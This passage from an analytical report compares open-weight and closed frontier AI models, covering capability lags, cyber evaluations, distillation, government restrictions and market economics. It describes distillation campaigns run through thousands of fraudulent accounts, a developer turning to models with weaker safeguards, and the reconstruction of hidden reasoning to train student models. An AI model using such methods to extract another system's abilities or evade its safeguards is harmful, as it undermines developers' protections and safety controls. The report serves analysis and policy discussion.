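The difference comes from the treatment of ties. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index for each. An open model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, so it can count as level with a model that beats it in 19 samples out of 20. The eight-point gap is calculated without this allowance.

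When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. This is close to the 6.4 months implied by the score gap, and the difference is well within the error, since the gap's 90% interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to 5.6 to 8.8 months. Six months is therefore a better estimate of how far behind open models were than four months, which is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

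Epoch AI describes the lag in 2026 as slightly longer than before. The evidence for an increase is weak, because the earlier interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months includes the new figure and the two calculations differ. The average gap has also hardly changed, rising from seven points to eight. On this index, open models have improved along with the leaders but have not caught up any further, which matches the weak reading of the rising tide argument.

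### Why some lags shrink and others don't

The lag that AISI measures on cyber tasks has shortened, while the lag that Epoch AI measures has not. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also uses other organisations' data to describe a gap that narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. These measurements use different tests and followers, but a lag can also shrink when the follower is not getting any closer.

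One possible explanation for the shorter lag in AISI's estimates is that the whole field sped up. AISI observed rapid progress in the cyber abilities of leading models up to February 2026. The middle of its estimated range for the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5. If the leaders were improving about 45% faster than in 2025, the lag would shrink by that much even if the gap in capability stayed the same. AISI does not separate this effect from real catching up.

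A look-back also ignores leaders' progress since the model that the follower matched. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Claude Opus 4.6 and was about as good at cyber tasks, but in between, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 was therefore far behind Mythos Preview despite its short lag behind Opus 4.6. In CAISI's results on ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones and Mythos Preview reached 57%. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

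The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave an early indication of the lag in July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Measured by the first successful attempt, an open-weight developer had caught up with Mythos Preview in about three months. But Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. One success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but a customer who wants reliable work would still see a large difference between the models.

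The date of measurement also matters. In October, Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Six weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index's tests, so the two reports may not be comparable.

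The Progress Index avoids that problem, and it also shows the leaders widening their lead. According to Raschka's dates, a closed model had reached 323 by 9 June, 337 by 1 September and 368 by 3 December, so the best closed score rose by roughly 14 points in the first 84 days and 31 in the next 93. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which put it 93 days behind in December. If its successors improve only as fast as the leaders did over the summer, they will need about six months to reach 368, and the lag will have doubled.

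### Which tests, and which models

Following developers appear closest to the leaders on tests they choose themselves. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI put it eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

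Estimates of Kimi K3's lag varied just as much. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. K3's lag was close to zero on Arena and about three months on the Progress Index, but it was far behind on the simulated attack.

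Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers train harder towards public benchmarks, since their models tend to do worse on private ones. CAISI's results fit this. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, DeepSeek scored 44% and Claude scored 60%. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them because American models did well on them.

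Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored well below Opus 4.6 on a public set of hacking challenges, at about 32% compared with 46%, and ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 did badly, is public too. These tasks are harder than most, and many take a long series of steps. The private tests are often hard as well, so comparing public and private scores partly measures difficulty. Separating the effects of secrecy and difficulty would require comparing public and private versions of the same kind of task.

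Because errors add up over many steps, lags should be longer on long tasks. AISI's results fit this, since GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months on short tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. But AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep to a plan for so long.

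Saturated tests hide lags altogether. On three sets of competition math problems, CAISI measured scores of 95% to 99% for GLM-5.2 and 95% to 99.5% for Mythos Preview. Any average that includes many of these tests makes followers look closer to leaders than they are.

Some errors have the opposite effect. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them. GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on the mathematics problems when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

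### Unreleased models and restricted access

Outsiders can usually date a capability only from the release of a model that has it, and the developer may have had that model for months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. Epoch AI expects unreleased models to make the true gap between open and closed developers larger than its estimate. Followers may also have unreleased models, but release dates would still understate their lag whenever leaders hold models back for longer.

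Release dates are the right basis for measuring lags in the market, because customers can only use released models. They are less suitable for judging who is ahead in building the next model, since developers can use unreleased models in their research.

For cyber tasks, the measured gap in ability between closed and open models is larger than the difference in what they will do for someone without special access. CAISI tested leading American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The public versions have these safeguards on, while GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's requests to develop an attack. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, because open models may bring similar abilities to people whom no company can monitor.

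Few people can run the largest open models on their own machines, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, which take up three terabytes of memory at one byte each, many times what a single data-centre chip holds. Most users therefore have to rent access from Moonshot or another company with the hardware, though this can still be cheap. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Model size is thus less of an obstacle to using these models than to keeping a private copy. People who need a private copy on ordinary hardware have to wait until a much smaller model reaches the same level.

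## How gains travel: replication, distillation and released weights

Followers may be only months behind because they do the same research in parallel, or because they benefit from the leader's work through published papers, the knowledge that something is possible, new staff, released weights, training on another model's answers, or theft. A channel narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and several of these don't.

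### Papers, precedents and people

Anyone, including the leading developer, can read a published method. DeepSeek has published several, including a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and richer companies are free to use them. A leader is unlikely to make every discovery first, so it gains from other people's papers, and it can test their methods at a larger scale.

Epoch AI considers whether developers with little compute might invent more, since they have a reason to try risky ideas: they lose less when a training run fails. But the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, and testing whether an idea still works at scale takes a lot of compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could copy finished training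 recipes.

Only followers gain from learning that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has succeeded, others put real effort into an approach they might have abandoned. But they still have to work out how to do it. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working.

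Employees who change jobs take with them details that never appear in papers. Some researchers left large companies to found or join smaller ones, such as Mistral AI in France, but others move the other way, and the large companies can pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. On balance, the movement of researchers may well favour the leading developers.

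### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. Training the model took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper gave enough detail about the design for others to attempt something similar, but OpenAI did not release the weights.

DeepMind trained a larger model than GPT-3, Gopher, in November and December 2020 but published nothing about it until December 2021. It therefore lagged GPT-3 by about seven months if measured to the end of training and about 18 if measured to publication. The South Korean company Naver and the Israeli company AI21 Labs announced models of GPT-3's class in May and August 2021. Researchers elsewhere had to wait until May 2022, when Meta gave them access to the weights of OPT-175B, a deliberate replication that it called comparable to GPT-3. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer, followed in July.

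Other attempts to match GPT-3 fell short. Huawei's PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but Huawei trained it on much less text. EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers that set out to replicate GPT-3, got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Each model used less than a third of GPT-3's training compute.

The main obstacle for these groups was getting chips, and the next was finding engineers who could keep a training run going for months on about a thousand processors. Secrecy doesn't explain this pattern well, since all of the groups could read the same paper. Meta's team had to restart the training of OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. Groups without a rich parent company needed a sponsor for their compute, as the group behind BLOOM did. OpenAI also kept advancing, and finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022,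 three months after Meta released OPT-175B.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models spread much faster. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and disclosed very little about how it worked. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months later, with its weights and a paper.

DeepSeek also seems to have used less compute to train R1 than OpenAI used for o1. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and, as a "speculative guesstimate", 4 × 10^25 for o1. For the o1 estimate, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that teaching it to reason added little compute, but OpenAI has confirmed neither. DeepSeek may have used a tenth as much compute, but the o1 estimate is too uncertain to establish that.

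R1 probably followed o1 sooner than OPT-175B followed GPT-3 because DeepSeek already had a strong model, V3, and could add reasoning to it through further training. A developer that wanted to match GPT-3 had to pay for an enormous new pre-training run. The speed of replication therefore depends on whether followers can add the new idea to their existing models. An advance that works only in models trained from scratch with ten times the compute would spread more slowly, as GPT-3's capabilities did.

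Release dates are also a poor guide to how quickly other leading developers understood the method. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic had a working version about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only in February 2025, five months after o1 and a month after R1. If the rumour is right, most of those five months passed after Anthropic already had the method working.

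A fast replication can be incomplete, as an earlier case outside language models shows. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition in late 2020. Within seven months, an academic team released its own version, RoseTTAFold, knowing the general approach but not the exact architecture or training method. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to values that Epoch AI read off a chart. It may have used about half the compute, though that estimate depends on assumptions about how fast the chips ran. DeepMind published its details on the day RoseTTAFold came out, so the academics had closed most of the gap without them.

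### Released weights and stolen ones

A developer that downloads another company's weights skips pre-training, the most expensive single run, and can concentrate on post-training, which can improve a model a lot. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the whole improvement to more post-training. Z.ai owned that base model, but a company without one could do the same with a released model.

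Released weights help small developers a great deal, but they help the closest followers much less, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models and followers can mostly download only each other's work. The leaders can study released models too, so the United States gets some of the benefit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

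The owner of the weights can also close this channel. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. Alibaba releases most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu went the other way and released ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example.

Theft of a leader's weights would help a follower more than any other channel. The thief would have the leader's current model, could remove its safeguards and could train smaller models on it without restriction. Hobbyists adapted Meta's LLaMA within weeks of its leak, which suggests how quickly stolen weights could be put to use. But the weights don't include the training data or the method, so a thief who could not train models would still fall behind when the leader finished the next one.

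### How distillation works

Distillation transfers abilities without access to the weights. In its original form, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. At each position in a text, training minimises

−Σ p_T(w) · log p_S(w),

where the sum runs over all tokens w, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to one continuation, 30% to another and 10% to a third. The student learns all three numbers from a single example.

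A competitor who buys access to a closed model usually sees only the text it produces. If the teacher happened to write token w*, the student can only minimise −log p_S(w*), and it needs many samples to discover that the other two continuations were plausible. People in the industry call this distillation as well, although Epoch AI considers the name inaccurate. In practice it involves these steps:

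1. The developer collects questions or tasks that cover the abilities it wants.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer discards bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the result of a calculation.
4. The student trains on the remaining texts, predicting them token by token.
5. Often the student then practises on its own through reinforcement learning, sometimes with the teacher grading its attempts.

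A student model learns almost nothing from a bare answer such as "42", while a worked solution of several hundred tokens shows it each step. The leading developers therefore now try hardest to protect their models' written reasoning.

Distillation favours followers by its nature, although a leader can distil its own large models into cheaper ones for its customers.

### What the student learns

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style more than its ability. That result applied to the chatbots of the time, which were mostly trained on short conversations. Training on long reasoning has worked better since.

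In the best-known example of distillation, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on examples generated by its own R1 model. Epoch AI lists their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
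| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but only about a third of its score on AIME. On GPQA, it kept very little of R1's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The MATH score alone would give the false impression that distillation had transferred almost all of R1's ability to a model that runs on a phone.

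The compute savings depend on the test in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the distilled models matched the GPQA scores of models trained with several times as much pre-training compute, and the MATH scores of models trained with several orders of magnitude more. Neither estimate includes the compute DeepSeek used to create the teacher model.

Other evidence covers a wider range of abilities but makes it harder to isolate the effect of distillation. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation but also changed other parts of the training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on how much distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini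 only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that require recalling many facts.

More recent experiments control the conditions better. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on reasoning from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers alone raised it only to 3.4%. A starting score below 1% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the gain probably came from learning the format. On the harder MATH problems, training on questions and answers alone gave 11.3%, and training on the commercial models' reasoning gave one to five points more, depending on which model supplied it.

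The difference between the two tests fits the Qwen results. A small student model learns a routine quickly but hard problem-solving slowly, even from a very good teacher model. However, these experiments measured scores, so they can't replace Epoch AI's rougher estimates of how much compute distillation saves.

### The accusations

In a February 2026 letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign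 to a company "with high confidence" through network addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic published a longer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in September. In it, the company accused seven Chinese developers but gave no count for one of them, SenseTime.

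| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count |

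These counts are hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic had earlier told two senators that Alibaba held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. Either the campaign grew very fast after that or the first count missed much of it. Also, not every exchange is training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its replies, and that Alibaba also used Claude to build training infrastructure and study model designs.

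Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggests a rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange. Epoch AI applies that figure to a cautious count of 10 million exchanges and calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek had needed only about 4 billion, in 800,000 examples, to distil R1 into the Qwen models. MiniMax may have had 25 times as much material, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The transfer would not have been 25 times as effective, because much of the material was probably repetitive and the student model's capacity limits how much it can learn.

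DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to perhaps 1.5 billion tokens by the same conversion. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert dismisses that amount as "only scratching the surface". He adds that nobody knows how much the company collected undetected or from other American models. His assessment does not cover the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later counted in two weeks of July, which is about 80 times as many.

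The US government went further than Anthropic. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled up to mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both of those US models came out after mid-2025, and R1 had come out that January. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 later in the year, which may explain part of the list, but the updates can't explain how the original R1 followed o1 so quickly.

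The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot had told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since a better architecture helps in pre-training and another model's outputs help mainly afterwards.

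At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The newspaper carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents, which found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. The review is better evidence that the practice is common than either side's statements, but it doesn't establish how much distillation contributed to any leading Chinese model. Critics and Computer Weekly have also pointed out that many people accuse the American companies of training on others' work without permission.

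### Can distillation make up for a tenth of the compute?

In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" but probably doesn't close it. In the theory section's illustrative calculation, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute was ten months behind, and narrowing the compute gap to a factor of 3.3 cut the lag to five months. If distillation is worth a factor of three, it could by itself remove about half of such a lag.

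On those numbers, a leader that paused would slow its followers somewhat, because they would run out of better outputs to copy. They would still catch up, since most of their work does not depend on the leader's model. The case for restraint is therefore only modestly stronger than it would be if followers worked entirely independently.

Epoch AI gives several reasons why distillation is limited, and they don't all apply equally to the companies in the dispute. One is that small student models learn less. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities, and scores fall from the largest Qwen model to the smallest. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, so that fall has little bearing on it.

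Distilled models may also be better at popular benchmarks than at other work. This fits CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to Claude on a public set of programming problems but fell far behind on an unpublished one. A model trained on a leading model's answers to familiar kinds of questions would show this pattern, but so would a model trained heavily for public tests without distillation.

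The leader can also withhold its best model. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 to selected users and has seen no attempts to distil them. Strong safeguards on a public model can similarly protect its capabilities in one field. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, gave up, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. But withholding a model costs the leader sales and works only until a competitor releases one that is as good.

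Finally, to reason well in many settings, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, so a follower needs its own reinforcement learning. That requires chips and many practice environments. Anthropic's September account describes Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi using Claude to build environments, write tasks and grade answers, which suggests that a follower can get some of the preparation from the leader's model, though it still has to run the training.

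Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, and also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges barely touched on those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells the product being distilled. It has not published the measurements, so outsiders can't check how large the effect is. If the effect is real, a follower could gain more general ability from distillation than narrow benchmarks suggest, and Epoch AI's estimate might be too low for a large company with massive access. "Several times" is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out twofold or tenfold.

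### Defences and restrictions

Anthropic announced new safeguards against distillation in October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting 90% to 99% less data. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its false alarm rate was below 0.1%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that these results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold. The safeguards also led Anthropic to give up trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and it now charges for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake.

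Even a cut of this size may leave a lot of data. If MiniMax had 100 billion tokens before, a reduction of 90% to 99% would leave between 1 and 10 billion. DeepSeek needed 4 billion for the Qwen models. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's percentages refer to reasoning and the 100 billion tokens cover whole exchanges.

Hiding the reasoning also gives only partial protection. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, and *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned something from summaries, though less than from the full text. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a separate model wrote plausible reasoning to go with the final responses of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A student trained on both scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K and 6.4 points higher on a set of 500 MATH problems than one trained on the responses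 alone. Developers can also buy logs of other people's conversations with a model, and limits on new accounts cannot prevent this.

The US government has threatened more action against distillation itself than it has taken. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible (CNAS, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted in June that export controls did not cover distillation. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of placing companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no such listing had followed by mid-October. China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures.

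The strongest government measure so far is a Commerce Department chip rule that took effect on 19 November. It covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some existing operators need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to such data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend on overseas data centres more than other Chinese developers do.

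Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was behind schedule by the end of the month. Either Anthropic's new defences against copying or the new limits on compute could have caused the delay, since they arrived within weeks of each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two should affect different stages of development. Losing access to Claude's outputs hurts post-training and should soon delay updates to existing models, while losing chips hurts the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. If updates slow down in early 2027 at companies that still have their chips, that will be the best evidence yet of how much they were learning from the leaders' models.

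## Market evidence: prices and revenue when leads are short

If a rival can offer almost the same model within months, a developer should struggle to charge much more than the model costs to run. Prices for a given level of capability have fallen steeply, but frontier developers' revenue has risen sharply. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that in each new era of language models, open models took about half as long as in the previous era to match the first leading closed model. It also estimated that Anthropic had added more than $65 billion of annualised revenue since May 2025.

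### Why theory predicts thin margins

Suppose two developers sell models that customers can't tell apart, and each pays $1 to generate a million tokens. If both charge $3, either can drop to $2.90 and take the whole market. The other then goes to $2.80, and so on until both charge about $1. At that price, neither earns anything towards its training costs. They still cut prices this far because the training money is already spent, and any price above $1 is better than losing the sale. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

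In their 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that the sale of model output fits this theory unusually well. At least three companies make frontier models that perform similarly, and customers can see this from public benchmarks. The companies have similar costs, can serve customers anywhere and can change their prices freely. Collusion would be hard because so many cheaper models are close behind. Routing software has also removed most of the work of switching between models. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a net margin of 5%, earning that back in five years would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year.

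Open-weight models offer the clearest test of price competition, because any company with enough chips can sell the same model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Sixteen companies there offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five outlets, all charging the same price. In July 2026, Hindustan Times reported that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model and that the cheapest outside seller charged $0.18. Sellers of an identical model can therefore undercut even the company that paid to train it. Closed models are only similar to one another, so their sellers have more room to charge a premium.

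### What happened to prices

The price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell 50-fold in the three years to mid-2026, from $20 per million tokens to $0.40, according to a Mozilla report that Business Standard summarised. That is about 3.7-fold a year. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open models, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek forced other sellers to respond in 2024. But better chips and algorithms also made models cheaper to run, so the fall in price alone doesn't show that margins fell.

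The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, but followed almost no trend for flagships. The capability of each tier changes over time, so today's economy model may match an old flagship. Customers therefore pay less each year only if they are content with last year's capability.

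Most of the decline comes from customers moving to cheaper models, not from developers cutting the price of existing ones. Nagle and Yue saw little change in prices within a model family during the summer of 2025. Vercel's AI Gateway passes requests from business software to many developers' models. The company's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the average price paid per token on the service fell by 13.6% in July 2026, but would have stayed flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60%. OpenRouter takes a flat fee of about 5%, so the average price of the tokens it sells must have fallen by about as much.

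Customers want finished work, however, and each job now uses more tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request on Vercel's gateway as Kimi K2.5 did, so the average request would have cost more unless the price per token had fallen twelve-fold. Du found that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models. A price index based on tokens can therefore fall while the bill for a typical job rises. Some of the extra cost is for harder work, since customers give K3 long tasks they would not have given K2.5. Measuring the trend properly would require comparing the cost of the same tasks, completed equally well, at different dates.

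Models available at the same time differ widely in cost per task. In July 2026, Hindustan Times reported averages from Artificial Analysis of $0.04 per task for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable. These figures exclude the cost of fixing the models' mistakes. Suppose that Fable fails at 10% of a company's tasks and DeepSeek's model at 40%, and that each failure takes $10 of an employee's time to fix. The average task then costs $3.75 with Fable and $4.04 with DeepSeek's model. If each failure costs only $5 to fix, DeepSeek's model is cheaper, at $2.04 compared with $3.25.

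### Revenue and margins

The most reliable revenue figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its share offering. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025. Annualised figures such as the $65 billion are weaker evidence because they project a short period over a whole year. The $65 billion figure and SemiAnalysis's projections for OpenAI both come from SemiAnalysis's own financial model. Press reports on Anthropic's finances have been fairly reliable. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* notes that the prospectus confirmed several earlier Reuters exclusives.

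*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of that loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge caused by the rise in Anthropic's own valuation, so it is weak evidence about competition. The operating loss was $693 million, about 4% of revenue.

Computing costs are more informative. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in that half-year, or 55% of its revenue, compared with 201% a year earlier, according to Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic needs computing power both to develop its models and to run them for customers. Even if all of this money had gone on running them, 45% of revenue would have been left over, whereas Bertrand competition would leave almost nothing. Anthropic therefore charges well above its running costs, but spends slightly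 more than the difference on research, staff and everything else it needs to stay at the frontier.

### Who uses open models, and who gets paid

From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and 96% of the revenue. Open models cost about a sixth as much per token, which explains most of the difference between those shares. Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens has since risen a great deal, to 69% in a snapshot from around August 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that their share on Vercel's gateway reached 62% on 22 August.

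| Platform | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| AI Gateway | April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| AI Gateway | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| AI Gateway | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| AI Gateway | 22 August 2026 | 62% | not given |
| OpenRouter | around August 2026 | 69% | not given |

The July shares imply that open models still cost about a sixth as much per token as closed ones. If the same was true on OpenRouter, a 69% share of tokens would give open models about 27% of revenue, so the 96% revenue share for closed developers is probably out of date.

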